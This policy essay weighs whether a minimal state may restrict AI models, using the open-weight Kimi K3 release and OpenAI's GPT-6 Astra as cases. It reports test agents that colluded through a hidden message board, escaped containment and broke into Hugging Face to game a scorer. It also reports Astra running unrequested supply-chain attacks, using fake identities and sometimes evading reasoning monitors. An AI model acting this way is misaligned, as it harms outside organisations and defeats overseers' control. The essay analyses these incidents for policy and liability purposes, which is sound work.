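An auditor or a kill switch can restrain a model only while its developer controls it. On 27 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI gave up that control over Kimi K3, one of the most capable models of the year, by posting its weights on a public website for anyone to download. No one can now recall the copies. To prevent such a release, a minimal state would have to stop a company that had attacked nobody, before anyone had used the model to commit a crime.

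### What Moonshot released

Moonshot had sold access to Kimi K3 over the internet since 16 July. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its file takes up 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The company also released a technical report and some of its software for running agents at scale (The Decoder, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*). On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, the model came second to Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5 (*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, 2026).

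Under the licence in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, anyone may copy, alter and sell the model without paying a fee. A company that rents out access to the model needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if its corporate group earns more than $20 million a year. Any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name. The licence requires users to obey the law but has no clause about weapons, and Moonshot accepts no liability for what users do.

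These terms protect Moonshot's income but do little for anyone's safety, since a licence will not deter someone who plans a murder. The disclaimer of liability can bind only people who accept the licence. The victims of an attack never accepted it, so a libertarian court should ignore the disclaimer when they sue.

Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested how well Kimi K3 could attack computers. They first published their results, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), four days before the weights came out. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models reached step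 28.5 on average. Another test used 41 flaws in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choosing on the target, while the best models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

The simulated network was easier to attack than a real one, because it had no defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, badly defended company once someone had given it access to the network. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The testers assessed only computer attacks, not whether the model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon.

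### Why a release is permanent

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses most of its ways to deal with misuse, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains. The programs that screen requests and answers are separate from the model, so people who run their own copy can leave them out. Refusals come with the download, but the developer produced them by adjusting the weights, and anyone who has the weights can adjust them again. Safeguards barely hindered AISI's tests of recent open-weight models.

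Police took three vials of Larry Wayne Harris's plague bacteria from his car. They could not recover Kimi K3 this way. A court could order a website to remove the weights, but existing copies would remain, and anyone who has one can make more. If Moonshot finds a dangerous fault, it can publish a safer version, but nobody has to switch to it.

For now, the size of the file limits who can run the model privately. Just holding its 1.56 terabytes in fast memory takes about twenty AI chips with 80 gigabytes each. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls the necessary computing resources considerable. Most users will pay a company that hosts the model, and Willison counted seven such companies on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. A host can monitor its customers, as the developer of a closed model can. Moonshot could require this of the larger hosts, which already need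 its agreement, but its published licence doesn't include such a requirement.

### The model as a tool

People who regard Kimi K3 as a tool can point to its uses. The chip maker NVIDIA (2026), which also offers the model, recommends it for software engineering, office work, reading documents and building applications. Businesses already rely on models of this kind. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a congressional report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. In August 2026, 60 per cent of American traffic on OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its own model on an earlier version of Kimi. American models can cost up to 30 times as much, and Airbnb said they offered less flexibility.

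Companies value open-weight models for more than their price. AISI points out that a company can run one on its own machines without sending its data to anyone, and that the supplier cannot change or withdraw a model the company depends on. The supplier's lack of control protects the company, but it also means the public cannot have the model recalled. A law that gave developers or officials a way to switch off every copy would also give them power over every honest user.

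Users can also direct what the model does, so if it finds a flaw in a bank's software, the bank can repair the flaw and a thief can exploit it. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan give a precedent in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. For years, anyone has been able to download automatic tools that find software flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders used them too, often with better access to the systems they were testing, and the tools became an important part of computer security. The two concede that the change was not painless. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars of damage, and teenagers brought down leading shopping sites.

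Finally, a downloaded model normally harms people only if someone chooses to use it that way. Rothbard would have the law pursue that person and leave the developer alone, since publishing a file invades nobody's body or property. Publishing weights may also be a form of speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers this unclear under American law but wants any licensing scheme for weights to include free-speech protections.

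Chlorine has more harmless uses than Kimi K3, yet the Chemical Weapons Convention still limits the purposes for which people may hold chlorine. The number of harmless uses therefore cannot alone settle whether a state may ban publishing a model's weights. But a ban does take more from people when it also prevents harmless uses. If the public owes compensation for such a ban, as Nozick's theory suggests, it would owe it to far more people than under a ban on plutonium.

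### Uranium and computing power

Kapoor and Narayanan were responding to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is dangerous enough to justify extraordinary government measures. They consider a measure more extraordinary if it restricts people because of harm that has not yet happened, if it burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, and if it bypasses the normal process of making law. A libertarian could object to a possession ban for the first two reasons.

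They argue that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons show how much such controls require. Governments needed a treaty, an international inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. These controls were at least partly enforceable because every nuclear bomb needs a material that is hard to make. AI has no equivalent, they say, since the main techniques are well known and rivals can match the best models within months. To keep dangerous abilities scarce, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then paid access to closed ones, and perhaps the movements of researchers. Officials would also have to start again with each new technology, whereas the nuclear controls have lasted for decades.

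Kapoor and Narayanan would rather make society harder to hurt. They want hospitals, schools and power companies to get help finding their own security flaws, and they want firms that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders. These defences work whether or not the attacker used AI. By libertarian standards, however, they still involve some coercion. Taxes would probably fund the hospitals' security, and a compulsory screening rule would restrict DNA suppliers that have harmed nobody. Screening could be voluntary, but an attacker would then look for a supplier that didn't screen.

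The case for controlling computing power is that training AI requires specialised chips, which a government can track much more easily than a file, though they are harder to control than uranium. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that a developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights, but thinks export controls can still work if they apply at the right points. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, an expert named Chan says that Chinese laboratories talk about their shortage of computing power "all the time".

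Moonshot nevertheless trained Kimi K3, which was weaker than the best American models at attacking computers. One would expect this if the controls slow Chinese developers without stopping them, though a single model cannot prove that the controls caused the gap. Chan adds that a shortage of chips makes publishing a model more attractive, because other companies can then run it on their own hardware. Chip controls may therefore have encouraged the kind of release that their supporters fear.

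Uranium and computing power also differ in how often a weapon maker needs them. Each new bomb requires more uranium, so a government that controls the material limits the number of bombs. An AI developer needs a huge amount of computing power only once, to train the model, and other people can then copy it for almost nothing. Chip controls therefore have to work before the weights are first released. After that, they can only limit how many copies run at once.

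A government could regulate large training runs instead of chips. California's legislature tried this in 2024 with SB 1047, which covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, but the governor vetoed it. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) think such a number is a poor guide to danger. Soon after the veto, OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by taking more time on each question. A small version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at programming and almost certainly fell below the bill's limit. Computing also gets cheaper, so a fixed limit eventually covers ordinary models too. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate the five to ten American companies that spend the most on frontier AI, regardless of which models they train.

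For a libertarian, a rule on training has a clear advantage over a ban on holding weights, because it affects a few large companies, whereas a ban would require the police to search the computers of millions of people. But a training rule still makes companies ask permission before they have endangered anyone, so it needs a justification. Kapoor and Narayanan think that controls could give defenders a few extra months at most. That is a fairly good reason to restrict a company if hospitals and banks use the time to repair their software, but a weak one if nobody does.

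### Arming everyone who downloads it

Moonshot's release gives the same abilities to everyone, now and in the future, including people a gun shop would refuse to serve. An arms dealer sells to customers one at a time and can refuse one who talks about murder. Harris's supplier became suspicious when he telephoned about his order, but anyone can download the weights without contacting a supplier.

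Even people who call the model a weapon do not claim that it can kill anyone unaided. It is at most a component, because an attacker would still need germs, a laboratory or a way into somebody's network. But some attackers already have those. Aum Shinrikyo had money, premises and the intent to kill many people, yet its attempts at biological attack failed. If such a group mainly lacks skill, a model that supplies the skill could help it more than more bacteria would.

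The risk grows with the number of people who have access. Suppose one person in a million would use a capable model to kill as many people as possible. By the same formula as for independent bomb owners, the chance that at least one such person has access is about 63 per cent if a million people have it, and above 99.99 per cent if ten million do. A closed model has as many users, but its developer can at least look for users who ask about nerve agents.

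Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, hackers have already used a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek to attack organisations in 14 countries. This does not show how many of the attacks would have happened without the model. Yao Shunyu, the chief AI scientist at Tencent, a Chinese technology company that also publishes models, expects models to become capable enough at computer attacks, and soon at biology, to do real harm.

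### Aiming, later decisions and purposes

Kimi K3 easily passes the aiming test, since its user can point it at a single network or just a spreadsheet. It may help someone create something nobody can aim, such as a contagious virus, but then the virus fails the test rather than the model. The Blocks do not count even a virus laboratory as a weapon, and a model that answers questions about viruses is further from being one.

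Rothbard's aiming test was never meant for people who supply others. He objected to force that strikes innocent people, and supplying rifles does not strike anyone, even if they are left loaded in every street. The test therefore does not apply to Moonshot's release, though one might call it indiscriminate because the company aims at nobody and cannot choose who receives the file.

Nozick's further-decision principle is more useful here, because publishing weights does no harm unless someone later decides to do wrong. Nozick noted that his principle would even protect a person who publishes the plans of banks' alarm systems. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that Congress considered a similar case after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, when Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making instructions over the internet. The version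 that passed covered only people who knowingly helped with a crime. Moonshot can be fairly sure that some stranger will misuse Kimi K3, but it does not know who or how, so a law like the one that passed would not cover Moonshot.

The comparison with alarm plans fits some dangers better than others. A bank can change its alarm once it learns that the plans are public. Software companies can likewise repair flaws that a model helps people find, if they have time. Protecting people from a virus is slower, because a vaccine takes months at best. Nozick's example therefore gives more support to publishing a model that is good at breaking into computers than to publishing one that is good at making viruses. It gives no support in cases where an AI agent chooses to attack without any further human decision.

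The purpose test depends on what each owner intends, so a software company's copy of Kimi K3 is plainly peaceful, but the same file becomes part of a weapon if its owner is using it to plan a mass poisoning. The weapons treaties also consider quantity, but quantity does not distinguish attackers from other users, because each needs only one copy. The police would have to discover each owner's purpose by other means, and they do not know who the owners are.

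The treaties' rule about types of material is more promising. A hospital laboratory may have a good reason to hold anthrax, but a bakery has none, just as a company that publishes a model for office work has little reason to include skill at growing pathogens. Some developers have begun to remove dangerous skills. Tencent reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, according to Ding and Anderson, and Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest flagship model, and American developers restrict who can use their most capable models for hacking. Xiaojian Li, who founded an AI safety company, thinks leaving attack material out of the training data achieves a lot for the effort but is not perfect. It can also hurt honest users, since a bank that tests its own defences needs a model that can attack them.

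| Test | Publishing a model with dangerous skills | A software company's copy | A copy used to plan a mass poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aiming | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, though the poison is not |
| Further decision | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden, as a step in a planned crime |
| Purpose | Allowed only if the skills serve a peaceful purpose | Allowed | Forbidden |

The software company may keep the weights under all three tests, so none supports a general ban on possessing them. The tests give different results for the poisoner because the aiming test depends only on what a weapon can do, while the others also depend on what its owner intends. This difference matters less than the one over publication, since any minimal state could arrest the poisoner for plotting murder. A libertarian can use the purpose test to demand that Moonshot remove skills nobody needs for peaceful work. But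 to forbid the release of a model whose dangerous skills also have peaceful uses, the libertarian must argue that the risk is too great or that an attack would leave no one able to respond. Both arguments depend on how much danger the model adds.

### The biology trial

The best direct evidence on beginners comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a laboratory. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The participants tried to learn skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence, such as keeping human cells alive and assembling DNA, and to produce a common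 laboratory virus.

The models did not help participants complete the core sequence of three tasks. Of the 77 who had models, 4 completed it (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6 per cent). Participants with models tended to get further through the steps of each task. More of them also succeeded at growing cells (69 per cent against 55 per cent), but chance could plausibly explain that difference. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have had no effect or even made success less likely.

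Part of the reason was that the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners could not easily spot the errors. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because it is easier to learn to handle cells by watching someone do it. Two-fifths of the participants with access to models also never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine.

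These results suggest that the models of 2025 did not turn beginners into virologists. They are also relevant to open-weight models, because the developers had switched off the programs that normally screen for dangerous biology. But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If models had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. The researchers had expected far more people to succeed, about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them.

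The trial also left out some of an attacker's hardest problems, such as getting the materials and setting up a laboratory, and did not test trained biologists. The models it used are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Other tests suggest that knowledge is no longer the main obstacle. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models outperform experts with doctorates at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. An expert who can recognise a bad answer might gain much more from such a model than the beginners in Boston did.

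Even a modest benefit could matter if the harm is large enough. Suppose that an attacker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of releasing a virus that kills 100,000 people, and that a model makes his success 1.4 times as likely. The expected number of extra deaths from each attempt is

100,000 × (1.4 − 1) × 1/1,000 = 40.

The trial cannot show that the same ratio applies to a whole attack, and nobody knows the true starting chance. But the calculation explains why two people can read the same result and disagree about a ban. A libertarian who accepts risk as a reason for using force needs to know both the added chance of an attack and the number of people it would threaten. The trial measures only a small part of that added chance.

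### How far open models lag behind

If open-weight models are well behind closed ones, defenders have time to prepare before everyone can obtain a dangerous ability without safeguards. AISI estimates that this lag has shrunk for the ability to carry out computer attacks. Through most of 2025, open-weight models matched the best closed models from 6 to 10 months earlier. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, was 4 to 7 months behind. It matched a closed model from February on short tasks and one from the previous November on long simulated attacks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a gap of 4 to 8 months for AI abilities in general.

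In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark (2026) concludes that the gap between models somebody can control and models nobody can control is shrinking. Clark works for Anthropic, which competes with open-weight developers, but AISI's figures support his conclusion. He also thinks open-weight models can look strong on tests but cope less well with unfamiliar problems.

Even if the lag is steady, the time defenders have may vary. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, improved sharply at attacking computers. A lag of 4 to 7 months would have given everyone that ability between August and November. AISI warns that it cannot predict from its results whether open-weight models will repeat the jump. Kimi K3 had not done so in July, and by November several of its Chinese competitors were deliberately limiting what they published.

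The lag is measured between open-weight models and closed ones, but a judge deciding whether to forbid a release would also want to compare the new model with those already available. A hacker without Kimi K3 could have used GLM-5.2, which reached step 11 of the simulated attack, while Kimi K3 reached step 17. Strictly speaking, Moonshot is responsible only for the difference. But if courts excused each developer because its model added only a little, many small additions could make a very dangerous ability available to everyone without any one company being at fault.

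DeepSeek built the comparison into a policy it published in December 2026, which covers computer attacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over the model. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that the company will test models without the safeguards that users could leave out. In each area, DeepSeek may publish a model that is weaker than the strongest open-weight models it uses for comparison. A model that is as strong or stronger needs further analysis, protective measures and approval. If the model also matches the best models of any kind, DeepSeek must document that the model is safely below the company's own limits before releasing the weights.

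A libertarian should welcome a developer that restrains itself voluntarily. However, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that the committee supervising the policy consists of DeepSeek's own managers and staff. The company promises not to release any model whose remaining risk it judges unacceptable, but outsiders who bear that risk have no say in the judgement. The policy also weakens over time because it compares DeepSeek's models with other open-weight models. If a less careful company publishes something more dangerous, DeepSeek's next model may fall into the lowest tier, and DeepSeek could then release it with fewer checks.

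## GPT-6 Astra and the agents that attacked Hugging Face

Moonshot gave its model to everyone, but OpenAI keeps the weights of its strongest models on computers it controls. In September 2026 it released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that it thinks can break into well-defended computer systems without human help. The public version refuses most requests to do so. Two months earlier, agents running on other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. Astra raises the question of whether a state may ban a model because of one dangerous ability. The break-in raises a different question, because OpenAI had never released the model mainly responsible and still lost control of what it did.

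### What OpenAI means by "Critical"

OpenAI classifies its models under its Preparedness Framework, which requires stronger safeguards as models become more dangerous. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out two ways for a model to reach the Critical level in computer attacks. A model qualifies if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks for them. It also qualifies if it can devise a new kind of attack on a well-defended target and carry it out from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

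OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said on 7 August that the company could not rule out this level for Astra. OpenAI announced the rating on 1 September, and Astra was the first model to receive it. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a test of writing attacks for known flaws. Since the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious browser flaws that had become public only that summer. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then set it to work on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it produced working attacks on both.

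This was OpenAI's assessment of its own product, but in December AISI provided an outside check. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no planted way in, and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that a newer version of Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the original Astra succeeded in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

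The models received only a goal and worked out their own methods, much as OpenAI's definition describes. But AISI had switched off their safeguards, no human was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

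### One dangerous ability in a general model

When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, it reserved the full hacking ability for a small group of testers. It planned to use a programme called Daybreak Blue to extend access to people who defend computer systems. The public version should refuse to write attacks on unknown flaws in hardened critical systems or to carry out a whole attack on a hardened target. When OpenAI tried to trick its models into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on separate screening programs to catch the attempts that Astra does not refuse.

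A law could treat all of Astra as a weapon or restrict only the hacking. The argument for banning the whole model is that its hacking ability can't be removed the way a machine gun can be unbolted from a lorry. A model finds flaws in software with much the same skills it uses to write and repair software. A thief who stole the weights could also train the model to stop refusing requests, and then use all its abilities.

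But most of Astra's users never hold the weights. A hospital may treat cancer with a radioactive source that a criminal could use to poison people. The state can require the hospital to guard the source without restricting the patients, who never take it home. Similarly, a rule about guarding the weights should apply to OpenAI, and a rule for customers need only cover the hacking. The state can't divide the rules this way for an open-weight model, because every customer receives the weights.

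OpenAI already treats the stored weights as dangerous. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes encryption, tighter access controls, and a pause on internal work that did not yet meet the new rules. If risk can justify force, a minimal state could require such precautions, as it might for plutonium. A ban on possession would be harder to justify, because defenders can also use the model to find security flaws before criminals do.

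Neither of OpenAI's conditions for the Critical level mentions deaths. An attack on a hospital or a power grid might kill people, but an attack on a payroll system mostly costs money. The Critical rating is good evidence that Astra is dangerous, but it doesn't put the model in the same class as nerve gas. The claim that an attack would leave no one able to respond needs separate evidence about how much harm it would do.

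Restricting only the hacking can also hinder legitimate work. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that the safeguards on American models hindered Hugging Face's investigation of the July break-in, and that it turned to the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to computer security. Rothbard's complaint that gun control disarms honest people has some force here. He could object to a state that made every other developer refuse as OpenAI does, but not to OpenAI's own refusals, since a company may decline to sell a service.

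### Attacks that nobody asked for

Before the release, AISI also tested whether Astra stayed within its instructions. It gave the model security tests in a simulation, with the programs that normally block hacking switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, Astra went outside the scope of the test and completed a supply-chain attack, hiding malicious code in software that other people would install. The rate was 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra invented identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

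Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

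These percentages do not predict how Astra will behave for ordinary customers. OpenAI's normal safeguards should block such attacks, and Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. AISI's figures may also partly reflect skill, since a better hacker completes more of the attacks it begins. In OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, which recreated the conditions of the July break-in and put tempting targets nearby, Astra never tried to reach the targets, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56 per cent of tests. But OpenAI conceded in a note added to the system card that the absence of failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

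AISI's results complicate the aiming test. Kimi K3 passes because its user can point it at a single network, but this assumes the model attacks only the targets its user chose. If an agent adds targets of its own, the user cannot confine its force to aggressors, and a supply-chain attack can reach everyone who installs the software. The Blocks might still let people own Astra, because they tolerate guided missiles that sometimes miss. But an owner can make a missile more accurate by improving its steering, whereas Astra was already excellent at reaching its targets and sometimes chose the wrong ones.

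### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began giving tens of thousands of agents a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to attack a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden code, known as a flag, as proof. OpenAI told the agents to use only that flaw and warned them that any other method would fail. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and many were probably impossible by the permitted method.

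The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found a way to leave messages for one another and reached the internet. Between 10 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran commands on dozens of its servers, and obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's messaging system.

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate. Two worked at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and the third at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control them. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimated that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents sent one another over 70,000 messages and files. Astra was not involved; about 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research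 model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

No human ordered the attack. OpenAI and the investigators agree that the agents were trying to pass their test, but describe the motive slightly differently. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) emphasises agents that tried to cheat by looking up solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Most agents had already worked out the right flag by a forbidden shortcut, and they expected the scorer to disqualify them for it. But OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, and the break-in did not improve the agents' scores.

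Some agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was wrong. One stopped because it had no authority to damage a real company's systems, but resumed after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". But of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was accelerating, over 90 per cent quickly joined in.

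The investigators had only six days at OpenAI and could not read more than a thousand very long records themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part, to analyse them. They did not notice it lying to them, but could not rule it out. They did not investigate whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

### When nobody makes the further decision

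Under Nozick's further-decision principle, there is a reason to leave a man with a bomb in his basement alone until he plans to set it off, because he must still decide to do so. In July, OpenAI's staff chose to start a test that led to the attack, but no person made a further decision to attack.

OpenAI could answer that the agents made the decision themselves. If an agent's choice counts as a person's does, the principle protects OpenAI as it protects someone who publishes the plans for a bank's alarm.

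This answer ignores why the principle is reasonable. A libertarian can leave the publisher alone because the burglar is responsible for the burglary. The burglar could have obeyed the law, he fears prison, and a court can make him repay what he took. An agent owns nothing a court could take, and switching it off when it was going to stop anyway is hardly a punishment. If the agents' choices excused OpenAI, nobody would answer for the break-in. This is true whether or not agents make decisions as people do, so a court would not have to settle that question first.

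The principle requires a decision to do wrong, so it still protects a developer whose customer deliberately uses an agent to attack someone. But in Weil's example of the agent that steals identities, the user decided only to start a business. The principle therefore does not protect that developer, who has no better excuse than OpenAI had in July.

### Time bombs, tigers and factories

Running such agents may resemble setting a time bomb, in that neither requires a further human decision before it does harm. But a time bomb has a known result, whereas OpenAI's staff did not expect the agents to attack Hugging Face, and only a small fraction of the agents they launched did so.

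That difference shrinks as a developer runs more agents. Suppose each run has an independent 29.2 per cent chance of ending in an unrequested attack, as Astra's did in AISI's simulation. The chance of at least one attack in ten runs is

1 − (1 − 0.292)¹⁰ ≈ 97 per cent.

At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 6.3 per cent, the chance is about 48 per cent. With safeguards on, the chance per run should be far smaller, but a developer may start tens of thousands of runs. In July, a single agent started the message board, and hundreds of others then joined the attack because of what they read there. Because agents can influence one another in this way, a developer who knows the rate per agent may still underestimate the chance of a large attack.

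Keeping a dangerous animal is a better comparison, because the keeper doesn't know when or whom it will attack. Under traditional common law, a man who keeps a tiger must pay for the harm it does if it escapes, however careful he was. The owner of a dog owes the same if he knew it tended to bite.

OpenAI had reason to know. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that one of the company's teams saw an agent using a message board in late May, along with cases of forbidden internet access, and that the company missed or failed to act on several other warnings. On 21 July, after the break-in, AISI announced that every model it had tested tried to cheat on its hacking tests at least some of the time, so other developers can hardly claim ignorance now.

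But OpenAI trained its agents, whereas a tiger's keeper did not make the tiger fierce. The company found that agents had cheated in increasingly complex ways during a training run used to develop the research model. Training then reinforced the cheating, which may have made the model more likely to cheat in July. In this respect OpenAI resembles the owner of an unsafe factory, who chose the machinery and can replace it. A chemical works may be useful, and its neighbours have grounds for complaint only if it runs without the tanks and valves needed to keep poison off their land.

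The factory comparison suggests that OpenAI's wrong was in how it ran the agents, but it makes the remedy look easier than it is. Unlike poisonous gas in a pipe, the agents searched for weaknesses in their containment. OpenAI had tested the containment beforehand, but the agents escaped through flaws that nobody knew about. This year's agents may also escape an enclosure that held last year's, whereas an inspector who approves a factory tank can expect it to hold the same chemical next year.

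### Banning the model, the test or the lack of containment

The break-in gives little support for banning the model. Stored weights do nothing by themselves, and OpenAI responded by quarantining the research model's weights. OpenAI also found that its agents' tendency to attack the systems around them can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs them with ChatGPT's software and instructions. If that is right, the danger depends much more on how somebody runs a model than on whether it exists. However, the figure comes from a company that a ban would hurt, and someone who stole the weights would not run them with OpenAI's software.

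A state could instead ban tests like ExploitGym, but developers need them to find out how dangerous their models are. Without them, OpenAI would have had little reason to restrict Astra. The state's own testers would also have to stop. When AISI ran one hacking task 122 times, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent used fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. A government that banned companies from running these tests while AISI continued would claim a right it denied its citizens. Rothbard made much the same objection to governments with nuclear weapons.

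A rule against running such agents without adequate containment would most directly address what OpenAI did wrong. The company could still keep the model, test it and sell access to it. Nozick's theory allows such a rule because the risk falls on strangers who never agreed to it. If a small laboratory could not afford the containment, the public might owe it some compensation for the disadvantage. OpenAI would have little claim to compensation, since it has already paid for stronger containment without being ordered to.

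Rothbard could not accept the rule, because an agent in an insecure enclosure has not yet attacked anybody. Once the agents entered Hugging Face's servers, he could let the company remove them and demand that OpenAI stop the test. But Hugging Face could not make that demand until it knew whose agents they were. It announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI did not connect the attack to its agents until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face locked them out.

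Adequate containment is hard to define in advance. If a court judges containment only by whether agents escape, the rule is in effect a liability rule. If officials must approve every enclosure, developers need licences even for harmless work. A better rule would require a few precautions that an outsider can easily check. OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of capable agents whenever they use tools in training or tests. When the monitor raises a severe alarm, the company expects staff to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI thinks its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. On 12 October AISI published its view of the practices that developers most urgently need, which could give a court a standard from outside the industry.

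Even this rule would need regular revision. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. If a law required only this kind of monitoring, a developer could comply fully while its agents did things that nobody noticed.

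### Whether it is enough to make OpenAI pay

Many libertarians would reject any advance rule as excessive. The agents escaped during tests and did limited harm. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report on the break-in, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). The victim is a company that can sue, and OpenAI can pay. Strict liability would make Hugging Face's case simple, and the warnings from May onwards would help it even under ordinary negligence law. OpenAI also corrected many of its mistakes voluntarily. It paused some of its most important training for two weeks and accepted significant costs and delays to its research.

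This reply is strong for the July break-in alone, but as a general policy, liability works only if victims find out who harmed them. Suppose each break-in costs its victims $20 million, and they trace one in four to the developer. The developer can then expect to pay $5 million per break-in, so it has too little reason to prevent them. Strict liability does not solve this, because a victim still has to know whom to sue.

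Similar break-ins elsewhere make it hard to see the attack on Hugging Face as a freak accident. Later in July Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to the systems of three organisations during hacking tests. In September, according to Help Net Security, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website for Medicare statistics and opened non-public files. None of these cases resembles a nuclear explosion, and a court could probably deal with each of them.

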